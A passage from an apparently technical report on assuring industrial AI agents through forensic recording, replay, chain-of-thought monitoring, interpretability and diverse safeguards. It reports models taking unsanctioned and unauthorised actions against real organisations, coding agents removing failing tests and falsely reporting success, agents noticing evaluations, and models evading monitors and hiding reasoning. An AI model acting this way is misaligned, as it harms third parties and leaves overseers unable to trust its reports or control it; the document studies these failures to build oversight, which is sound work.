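Before the agents start work, the owner seals and publishes a readiness profile. It lists the channels the system will record and the known channels it will not. It also sets out what the owner will store for replay, which conditions will raise an alarm, how long the owner will keep records and what other organisations will share. After an accident, investigators can use the profile to distinguish evidence that has gone missing from evidence the owner never planned to collect.

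During operation, components called witnesses record events at five points that an agent must pass through to act. The witnesses are ordinary software, so they cannot take instructions from text in a message. They keep their signing keys in protected hardware. They number the entries on each channel, link them in a hash chain and continuously publish the hashes.

| Capture point | What it might record for a reactor |
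|---|---|
| Call to the model | The prompt, including the sensor readings, and the model's output |
| Tool call | A request to set the temperature to 78 °C, and the tool's reply |
| Message between agents | A scheduling agent's request for more product |
| Memory write | A note that one temperature sensor reads high |
| Delegation | The scheduling agent's permission for another agent to change the feed rate |

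None of these points is on the plant itself. A witness at the tool call would record that the PLC accepted 78 °C, but not whether the cooling valve moved. An industrial owner would need to add plant measurements as a sixth point.

Software combines the entries into a graph showing which events could have influenced others. The graph includes the agent's explanations of its own actions but gives them no causal links, because they may not give the real causes. While the agents are running, the system can also raise an alarm if there is a gap in the numbering or if a memory entry relies on untrusted text that nobody has checked. It can then hold an action until a person signs for it, but on a reactor this is safe only if the process can tolerate the delay.

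What investigators may conclude depends on the quality of their evidence, which HANSARD grades in four tiers.

| Tier | Evidence | Strongest permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story put together from the log | A hypothesis to investigate |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that nobody altered it and that the recorded channels have no gaps | What the record contains, and advice on repairs |
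| E2 | E1, plus replays that test the suspected cause | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus matching records from independent witnesses in separate organisations | Which person or company was behind the agent |

The owner's preparations limit the tier that investigators can reach. At readiness level L0 there is no sealed record, so they cannot go beyond E0. L1 requires the owner to list the recorded channels, store the data for replay and declare the alarm thresholds, which makes E1 and E2 possible. L2 adds standing agreements to share records with other organisations, and E3 is possible only at this level. If a supplier runs the agent and the owner runs the reactor, they need such an agreement before an accident.

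The tiers could be useful even if nobody builds the rest, because an owner could apply them to existing logs. The owner would often find that the cause given in an accident report rested on E0 evidence.

### A recorder that exists

In September 2026, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built and measured a simpler system, described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). For each action, their prototype records what the agent proposed, which checks it passed, who approved it, what ran and what changed. It also records the information the agent used, the version of its code and any other agent that delegated the task. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning.

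The prototype hashes every event, groups events into batches of 100 and publishes one code per batch on a public blockchain. Two companies in a dispute can then check a record without having agreed beforehand on a trusted third party. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each stage added.

| Configuration | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions detected | Rival versions of history detected |
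|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 48 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| Chain and batches | 49 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, batches and publication | 48 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed one position in ten, the last entry in the log, because no later entry depended on it. With the full system, about 1 event in 100 took some 30 milliseconds because the prototype had to prepare a publication at the end of each batch. The estimated cost of publishing the codes for 100,000 events was $2.30.

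An agent that acts once a minute would produce about 270 megabytes of 512-byte entries a year, and full snapshots of the plant's sensors would add to that. But a batch would take 100 minutes to fill, and an intruder could rewrite its entries before they were published. Publishing every minute instead would cost about $1,200 a year at the same fees. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that the challenge is to make this kind of preparation cheap enough to be the default. Judging by these figures, computing cost is not the obstacle for slow industrial agents.

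Most of the test events were synthetic, and the 38 real ones came from five coding sessions. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in it. HANSARD aims to detect such omissions on its recorded channels, but nobody has measured whether it would. An owner can therefore buy or build proven protection against alteration, but must check completeness separately by comparing the record with the PLC's log and the plant's measurements.

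### Replaying an episode with one event removed

A complete record gives the order of events but does not identify their causes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that the best methods on one benchmark identified the step that caused an agent's failure only about 14 per cent of the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that no reading of a finished log can separate a cause from something that happened alongside the failure, so investigators have to change the suspected cause and run the episode again.

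*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives the calculation. If *U*(*τ*) measures the outcome of an episode *τ*, the effect of an event *e* is

Δ*U*(*e*) = *U*(*τ*) − *U*(*τ* without *e*).

Suppose an agent raises a reactor's feed rate at 02:00 and reduces its coolant flow at 02:10, and the pressure passes its limit at 02:25. Investigators restore the agent and a simulated reactor to their state at 02:00 and run the episode 100 times, and the pressure passes the limit in 90 runs. They then remove the feed increase and run the episode another 100 times, and the pressure passes the limit in 20. The feed increase therefore raises the probability of passing the limit by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 0.8.

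In Shah's method, the agent makes one decision again, rather than having it removed. All later decisions may then change too, so an early, irrelevant step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still significantly changes the outcome. On a reactor, this would also show how late an intervention could still have worked. Shah has validated the method only on small invented processes with known causes.

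To make a replay possible, the owner has to store:

- the exact model, prompt, tool descriptions and memory
- the sampling settings and the state of any random-number generator
- every reading and tool reply, with its time
- the plant's state, including valve positions, PLC programs, alarm limits and bypasses
- the version of the simulator.

A saved state can easily omit something needed to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a software environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state and checked by hash that it was identical to the original. The restored runs still differed from the live one in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time, because the saved states did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they stored that too, every run matched.

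Several copies restored from the same state matched each other, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the error. Investigators should first replay the episode unchanged and compare the replay with what actually happened.

On a plant, the recorded readings stop being valid as soon as the replayed agent does something different. Without the feed increase, the reactor would have been cooler at 02:05 than the historian shows. HANSARD takes tool replies from the record during a replay, which works for events before the agent's actions change but not for later temperatures. A simulator has to supply those, and any error in it carries over into the finding about the cause. As a minimum check, the simulator should reproduce the recorded temperatures when investigators feed it the recorded commands. Even if it passes, the altered episode may enter conditions in which nobody has measured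 the plant.

### When several agents share the cause

Replaying an accident with one agent removed at a time can make every agent look blameless. Suppose two agents have the same production target and can both open a tank's inlet. The first opens it and the tank overflows. In the replay without the first agent, the second opens the inlet and the tank still overflows, so the first agent appears not to have caused the accident. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of such redundancy to hide responsibility "attribution laundering".

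They measure the pattern with a synergy residual:

*ρ* = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each one) / effect of removing all agents

Suppose that removing either agent alone prevents the overflow in only 5 per cent of replays, while removing both always prevents it. The individual effects are 0.05 each and the joint effect is 1, so

*ρ* = (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) / 1 = 0.9.

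Now suppose the agents work in series: one calculates how much to add and the other opens the valve. Removing either one always prevents the overflow, so

*ρ* = (1 − 1 − 1) / 1 = −1.

A value near 1 means no agent was decisive alone and the combination produced the harm. A value of 0 or below means individual agents could have averted it. Engineers can use this difference to choose a repair. When the agents work in series, correcting either one would have been enough. When they are redundant, replacing one achieves almost nothing, so engineers have to change the shared target or put a limit on the valve.

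Sardianos and colleagues also report the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint effect among agents by averaging over the orders in which they could be removed. Each agent's value is 0.5 in both examples, so the residual is needed to tell the two arrangements apart.

Investigators can still blame the first agent in the redundant case. They can replay the episode without it while keeping the second agent inactive, as it was in the actual episode. The inlet stays closed and the tank does not overflow, so the first agent's action was a cause.

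Nobody has calibrated the residual against real accidents or studied it where agents are partly redundant and partly in series. Plants use redundant equipment to keep running after a failure, so a high value is not evidence of bad intent.

### When replay is impossible

A language model hosted by a supplier may give different answers to the same prompt, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah explains that this happens because the supplier's computers process many customers' requests together, and rounding varies slightly with the size of the batch. If the model has not changed, investigators can replay the prompt many times and report the range of answers.

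Investigators may be unable to establish which version of a model was in service at the time of an accident. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models over the internet. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one described in its safety report. One model name, deepseek-chat, covered ten documented releases over 19 months. A fixed random seed can reduce variation in the output of one version, but it cannot keep that version in service.

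The change in behaviour can be large. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a 2023 measurement in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent in three months, under the same version name. If investigators replay an accident with a changed model, they learn what the changed model would have done. Sardianos and colleagues recommend withholding tier E2 in such cases, so the record could show what happened but not support a finding about the cause.

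An owner can avoid this by running the model on its own computers and keeping a copy of every version. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time, with a fixed seed, repeated its output exactly. A learned controller is even easier to reproduce, since it is usually a small file that gives the same command for the same inputs. The owner has to choose between a hosted and a local model before installation, and that choice may determine whether anyone can explain an accident.

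### A manifesto for industrial agents

In February 2026, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment* made records a condition of trusting an agent. Their manifesto lists five questions for owners to answer before they give an agent authority to act. Two concern records, namely whether owners can restore the complete state of the plant at the time of any decision and whether they have audit trails that link decisions to their context. The other three concern hard limits, a check between the agent's proposal and its execution, and the ability to update a rule for every agent at once. An owner who cannot answer yes to all five should not yet deploy the agent autonomously.

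The requirement to restore the plant's state is sound, because nobody can replay a decision without that state. The audit trail is also supposed to show why the agent chose an action, but no log of an opaque model can show that. The log can record the alternatives the software generated and the reasons the model gave, but those reasons may not be the true ones. The manifesto also requires the same validated action whenever the plant is in the same state. A language model that samples its answers cannot meet this requirement by itself, though a fixed check on its proposals can at least give the same result each time.

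The manifesto does not measure whether these conditions reduce accidents. Its lead author, Van Schalkwyk, works for the industrial software company XMPro. The manifesto presents digital twins as uniquely suited to the task and advises agent developers to consider partnering with companies that sell them. Its conditions are a useful checklist, but its case for digital twins needs independent support.

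### Do records only explain past harm?

A forensic record can change decisions before anyone is hurt, most quickly by showing that a claim in the safety case is false. But it cannot directly control the plant, and investigators often read it closely only after an injury.

Supporting the claim that the reactor has at most 0.1 dangerous excursions a year takes 30 years without one. Two or more excursions in the first year could undermine the claim, because the chance of that would be about 1 in 200 if the true rate were 0.1. Zhao describes the same imbalance for claims that an agent always follows a rule. One authenticated exception refutes such a claim, but supporting it requires a record of every action.

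Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, provide more data. Suppose the pressure crosses the alarm limit 20 times in a year. At 95 per cent confidence, the underlying rate is between about 12 and 31 a year. If there are 45 crossings in the year after a software update, chance is unlikely to explain the increase, and the owner can reduce the agent's authority before an accident happens.

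These counts predict accidents only if the accidents would develop in the same way as the events counted. An agent that puts the wrong chemical into a vessel may cause a disaster without any earlier pressure alarms. Somebody also has to act on the counts. At Buncefield, the gauge had stuck repeatedly before the explosion and was still in use.

Refused commands show what an agent would have done without its safeguards. Joo and Kim mention two commands that other software rejected before they reached the air-handling plant's safety layer, because they named setpoints that no one is allowed to write. These are as informative as the commands the layer itself refused, but a count taken at the layer misses them. The owner should therefore record attempts as close to the agent as possible.

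Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for a company that sells control software for agents, use refusals to discover actions that nobody has written rules for. Their system keeps one row for each type of refused action, because an agent that keeps retrying could otherwise fill the database. A plant's owner should also record the number and times of the attempts, since fifty attempts in a minute suggest a different fault from fifty in a year. Oswal and Cadeddu report no measurements of how well their method works.

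Records can also test the assumptions behind other evidence.

| Assumption | Evidence that depends on it | Record that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances change the reactor's temperature by at most 3 degrees per step | The barrier-certificate proof | Measured temperatures, compared with the model's predictions |
| The tank's inlet valve closes within 30 seconds of starting to move | The monitor's threshold | Valve position readings during each closure |
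| The simulator behaves like the plant | Simulated tests | Recorded commands run through the simulator, with the results compared |
| The agent is the version that engineers tested | All evidence about the agent | Hashes of the model, prompt and tools |

If the inlet valve starts taking 40 seconds to close, the tank's level will rise another 0.10 metres during closure. Engineers can lower the monitor's threshold as soon as they see the slower closures in the record, without waiting for an overflow.

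A forensic record can't justify a first deployment by itself, because an agent that has never controlled the plant has no record of doing so. Records from an advisory period or another site can help, but operators filter the agent's actions during an advisory period, and another site has different equipment. The owner still needs tests, proofs and safeguards to support the decision to switch the agent on.

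Before an accident, engineers can establish whether the recorder works. Zhao proposes testing the audit method on records with known violations, then deleting entries to see whether auditors still reach the right verdict. On a reactor, engineers could also send a harmless command by an unrecorded route, cut the network connection or give the agent a false reading, and check that a comparison with the plant's data reveals each one. They should then try to replay an ordinary hour of operation, because if they cannot reproduce that, they have little chance of reproducing an accident.

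## Can the agent's own reasoning count as evidence?

Replaying an episode can show which event led an agent to act, but not what the agent would do in an upset nobody has recorded. Engineers could predict that with more confidence if they could read the agent's reasoning. They can examine three things: the text a language model writes before it acts, the explanation it gives afterwards, and measurements of the model's internal numerical activity. A learned controller that turns sensor readings into valve positions writes no text, so engineers can examine only its internals.

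### What each would have to show

The reactor's owner may want to claim that the agent will cut the feed whenever the pressure rises dangerously, even in upsets that nobody has tested. The agent's written reasoning would support this claim if it reliably included whatever determines the agent's commands. If the agent then wrongly decided to keep feeding the reactor at high pressure, the mistake would be visible in its reasoning.

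An agent's explanation of a past action counts as evidence only if it correctly predicts what the agent would have done under different conditions. If the agent reports that it cut the feed because one pressure reading rose, it should not cut the feed in a replay where that reading stays flat. A measurement of the model's internals must identify the activity that represents pressure, show that changing this activity changes the command, and rule out other pathways that could produce the same command.

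Each method also needs a known error rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method catches at least 9 in 10 dangerous decisions, engineers must test it on 29 independent examples, and it must catch them all. To show that it catches at least 99 in 100, they need 299 examples, again with no misses. A well-run plant will not produce that many dangerous decisions, so engineers have to provoke them in a simulator. Provoked decisions may be easier to spot than ones that arise by themselves.

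### Does written reasoning contain the real cause?

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning includes the cause of its answer by introducing a cause themselves. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions, biasing the prompts either by making option A the right answer to every worked example or by having the user suggest an answer. Accuracy across 13 kinds of task fell by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' reasoning almost never mentioned the bias and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

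Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave such models questions with and without a hint, then examined the cases where the hint had changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

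A plant owner could run a similar experiment by having engineers add a misleading note to a simulated shift log, check whether it changes the agent's setpoints, and count how often the agent's reasoning mentions it. At the 2025 rates, a reviewer who relied on the agent's written reasoning would miss the real cause more than half the time. Current models may score differently, so the owner would have to test the specific agent.

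An agent can also mention a relevant consideration in its reasoning and get it wrong. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

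Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Nobody can tell from such a transcript alone whether the mistaken belief caused the attack or was only an excuse for it. The result is also a reason not to rely on asking a plant agent what it would do, because an answer that it would never isolate a relief valve is poor evidence that it won't.

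### The case for monitoring it anyway

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can be worth monitoring even if it is incomplete. Their main argument is based on the design of transformers, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones as the model produces each piece of text. It can return to the earlier layers only through text the model has already written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, though Korbak and colleagues consider that tendency less dependable.

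Agents' written reasoning has exposed misbehaviour in practice. Some models have written plainly that they were about to exploit a flaw in a task or follow an instruction they had found on a website.

An alarm from a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's commands is dangerous, and the monitor flags 60 per cent of the dangerous commands and 1 per cent of the safe ones. A flag raises the probability that a command is dangerous from 0.1 to 5.7 per cent, which is high enough to justify holding the command for review if the process can wait. Without a flag, the probability falls only to 0.04 per cent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. A plant's instruments usually provide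 a second clue by showing the effects of a bad command.

The argument from working memory is weak for short decisions, and many dangerous commands are short. Raising a feed rate, for example, takes one number. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes it a condition of such a safety case that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. An agent with unrestricted write access to a reactor could hardly meet that condition, so limits outside the agent would have to meet it instead.

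### Why the window may be closing

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile. They warned that training which rewards only results could make the reasoning less readable, that training it to look good could make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision, and that new designs might let models reason without writing it out.

By late 2026, there was evidence that models needed to write out less of their reasoning. UK AISI measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. These times estimate difficulty for people, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to plant decisions. But choosing one setpoint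 may need far less reasoning than a 40-minute problem.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better text prediction in initial training and to some design changes. OpenAI also found that later training can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. It expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, although it describes both measures as imperfect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. If the report is correct, this design weakens the assumption behind the argument from working memory.

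In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews to forecast a decline in monitorability in *Loss of Oversight*. That December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Recent models are also better than earlier ones at evading some monitors.

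Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. The standard measure is mutual information. For a prompt *X*, reasoning *C* and output *Y*, it is

*I*(*C*; *Y* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *C*),

where *H* is uncertainty. Suppose that, given the same prompt, an agent raises the feed half the time and lowers it half the time. The uncertainty is one bit. If the reasoning always reveals which it will do, it supplies the whole bit. If the reasoning reads the same either way, it supplies nothing and no monitor can use it.

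In their summary, Bakker and Anwar report improvements in all three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative. They have not yet established how well the gains survive further training. Even a high score shows only that the reasoning predicts the action. That is enough for a monitor, but if something other than the reasoning causes the action, the reasoning may stop predicting it in an unfamiliar plant upset.

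### Explanations given afterwards

An agent's explanation after the work can be less candid than its earlier reasoning. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. In one session, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user in its summary that it had converted the tests successfully.

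A rate of 2 per cent would be high for an agent that reports to a control room many times a day. The air-handling agents in Korea reported setpoint changes they had never made. An agent's explanations are still useful as hypotheses. If an agent attributes a feed cut to a faulty flow meter, engineers can get evidence for or against that explanation by inspecting the meter and replaying the episode with a correct reading.

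### Tests that the model recognises

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Models do not always write such suspicions down, as Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos 5 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model.

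cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes results that Anthropic obtained for the Mythos 5.2 card using tools that read the model's internals. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, this evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

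The gap matters when someone has to interpret a good result. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in the tests after the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A plant owner could face the same question whenever a new version of an agent passes more tests than the last.

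Suppose a language-model agent handles 3,000 independent simulated upsets without a failure. Normally, this would show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 of them. But if the agent suspected a test in 96 per cent of the runs, only the other 120 show how it acts when it does not suspect one. With the same confidence, those 120 runs show only that it then fails in at most 1 in 40.

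An agent may act the same whether or not it suspects a test, but someone has to show that it does. Engineers could run the same upsets with and without obvious signs of a test, such as perfectly smooth readings, and compare the failure rates. Shadow operation removes many of these signs because the readings come from the real plant, though an agent may detect that its commands have no effect. A small learned controller has no concept of a test, but its commands can still depend on something found only in the simulator.

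A model can also mistake real equipment for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after such disclosures. An industrial owner should never tell an agent that it is in a simulation when the agent can reach a live controller.

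### What can engineers read inside the model?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. Much of their work concerns neurons, units in the network that respond to particular inputs and contribute to the calculation. Researchers long believed that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts, so they trained extra models to separate those concepts into features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that neurons describe a model's calculations about as compactly as these features do.

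Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles" and estimates that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits. Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

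A model's decision can be unreadable even when its individual parts are readable. If 2 to 4 per cent of poles are unexplained, a model with a million neurons, each with two poles, would have 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained poles. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest does, but about twenty times as many neurons for each piece of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) states that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether interpretability methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

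The methods are already useful for investigation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped auditors find hidden behaviours that further training had given a model. It also found that most of the "unlearning" methods tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand models completely towards detecting unspoken misalignment and finding the causes of incidents.

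A claim about plant control would need more evidence than this. Researchers would have to find the activity inside the model that represents high pressure and check that it responds to a reading of 9.8 bar as well as to the words "high pressure". They would have to show that this activity governs the agent's commands throughout the operating envelope, including start-up, and that no unexplained neuron can override it. They would also need to know the method's error rate on plant data. The plant owner would need access to the model's internal values, which suppliers of hosted models don't normally share, and would have to repeat the work after each update.

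### What opacity takes from each source of evidence

Thirty years of testing without an excursion support the same upper limit on an agent's failure rate whether or not anyone understands its reasoning, provided the agent does not change. But if its reasoning is opaque, the test results can't justify conclusions about conditions outside the trial. For example, success against a 3-degree disturbance is little evidence that the agent can handle a 6-degree one.

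The formal proof that the PLC never passes on a temperature target above 85 °C does not depend on understanding the agent's reasoning. A proof about a small neural controller also holds even if nobody can interpret the network, because the verifier only calculates with the network's values. But engineers who cannot interpret a controller lose a chance to notice missing requirements. Someone reading a conventional program may see that it ignores the stirrer, even if no written requirement mentions it. The same omission could go unnoticed in a large network that has been proved to meet its written requirements.

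A runtime monitor can still calculate whether a command could take the reactor beyond its recoverable region, but it cannot reliably determine the command's purpose. If an agent asks to bypass a pressure trip, citing a sensor test, the monitor should give that reason no weight and should check that a test is scheduled and that a substitute protection is working.

Even when an agent's reasoning is opaque, forensic records can establish what happened, and replay can show that removing an event changes the outcome. HANSARD already excludes an agent's self-reports from its causal findings. But without access to the agent's reasoning, engineers cannot infer the general fault from one cause. A replay may show that a misleading maintenance note led the agent to raise the feed, but not whether the agent would obey any note, only notes about maintenance, or only notes from that author. To find out,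 engineers have to vary the note over many replays, and they cannot assume that fixing this case has fixed the others.

### Are bounded actions enough?

After its July incident, UK AISI concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. The equivalent on a reactor is to restrict the agent's commands and fit independent trips, so that the safety claim never depends on the agent's reasoning. Verma objects in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. Winter argues more generally in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI should not become more capable at the expense of scrutiny.

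The dispute is about hazards that the limits do not cover. Suppose an agent would cause a fatal accident from such a hazard once in 1,000 years, which is 100 times the reactor's target frequency. If people reading its reasoning stopped 60 per cent of these accidents, one would still happen every 2,500 years, or 40 times the target. They would have to stop 99 per cent to meet the target, and nobody has shown that reading an agent's reasoning can do that. Removing the agent's access to the equipment involved would be more effective and easier to verify, so limits on its actions are a stronger basis for a numerical safety claim than its reasoning.

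Verma's objection is stronger when the owner is looking for hazards to add to the list. If an agent's reasoning shows that it is considering a drain valve to lower the level quickly, engineers can block that action before the agent sends the command. They can act on this warning without assuming that the written reasoning is complete.

Tight limits may also rule out the right response to a fault that nobody listed in advance. In that case, engineers can treat the agent's written plan as an argument to check. For example, they can test in a simulator whether closing a particular valve would stop the inflow, and the result does not depend on whether the plan contains the agent's real reasons. If an upset allows only seconds to respond, nobody can check the plan, so the agent has to stay within limits that engineers have already justified.

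## How strong is the case when the sources are combined, and how long does it hold?

An owner who cannot rely on an agent's reasoning can still use testing, formal verification, runtime monitoring and forensic records. These methods have different weaknesses, which is the main reason to use them together.

| Source | Claim it supports | When the evidence arrives | Main assumption | Effect of opaque reasoning | Effect of a model update |
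|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The agent's failure rate is below a stated figure | Before use, then slowly during it | The tests resemble real operation | Results say little about untested conditions | The count restarts |
| Formal verification | A modelled part meets a written requirement in every case | Before use | The model and the requirement are right | Proofs still hold, but nobody can read the agent to spot a missing requirement | Proofs about the agent lapse, while proofs about the PLC stand |
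| Runtime monitoring | The plant stays clear of the hazards on a list | During use | The sensors and the fallback controller work | The monitor cannot judge a command's purpose | The monitor still works, but may have to act more often |
| Forensic records | What happened, and sometimes why | After each event | The record is complete and out of the agent's reach | One known cause does not reveal the general fault | Old records describe the old version, and replay needs a copy of it |

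Of the four sources, only a runtime monitor can stop an accident. The others supply evidence about the agent, the monitor or the plant. An owner can therefore combine them in two ways. One is to put a second safeguard behind the first, so that an accident requires both to fail. The other is to support a single claim with two kinds of evidence, in the hope that they won't both be misleading. In either case, multiplying the two chances of error can give a figure that is far too low.

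### A complex channel with a simple one behind it

The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and its designers had to show that it would fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows what an assessor can claim for such a pair.

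Two safeguards that each fail on 1 demand in 100 will both fail on 1 in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. They are not independent if the same demands are hard for both. Suppose 2 per cent of demands are hard, and each safeguard fails on half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each still fails on 1 demand in 100 overall. If their failures among the hard demands are independent, both fail on a quarter of those, which is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 of all demands, or 1 in 200. This can happen even if separate teams built the two safeguards without communicating.

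Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by considering how likely the simple channel is to be imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand, rather than how often it fails. Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect.

- If A works, the system is safe.
- If A fails and B is perfect, B acts and the system is safe.
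- If A fails and B is imperfect, the calculation assumes that B fails too.

The last assumption is pessimistic, since an imperfect channel may still handle nearly every demand. It leads to a simple bound:

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ *p*A × *p*B.

If A fails on 1 demand in 100 and B has a 1 in 50 chance of being imperfect, the pair fails on at most 1 demand in 5,000.

This multiplication also needs independence, but a weaker kind. Once the assessor knows *p*A, learning that B is imperfect must not change the probability that A fails on the next demand. Hard upsets no longer violate this condition, because B's imperfection is a property of its design and does not vary from one upset to the next.

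In practice assessors have only estimates of the two probabilities, and the estimates can be linked. If A fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the designers of both channels misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby use a third number, *C*, to represent all such shared doubts, and assume that the system always fails if any of them is justified. The bound is then approximately *C* + *p*A × *p*B. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, based on the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. For the example above, this raises the bound only from 2 to 2.1 in 10,000.

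The calculation also leaves out hardware failures, which a plant owner has to add. If B acts through its own valve, and that valve sticks 1 time in 100, the second factor becomes 1/50 + 1/100 and the bound rises to 3 in 10,000. If A and B share that valve, the pair fails at least 1 time in 100, however good the logic is.

### What could justify the 1 in 50?

To interpret the probability of imperfection, Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that a given development process might have produced for the same task. A probability of 1 in 50 means that one in 50 of those programs would contain a fault capable of causing a failure.

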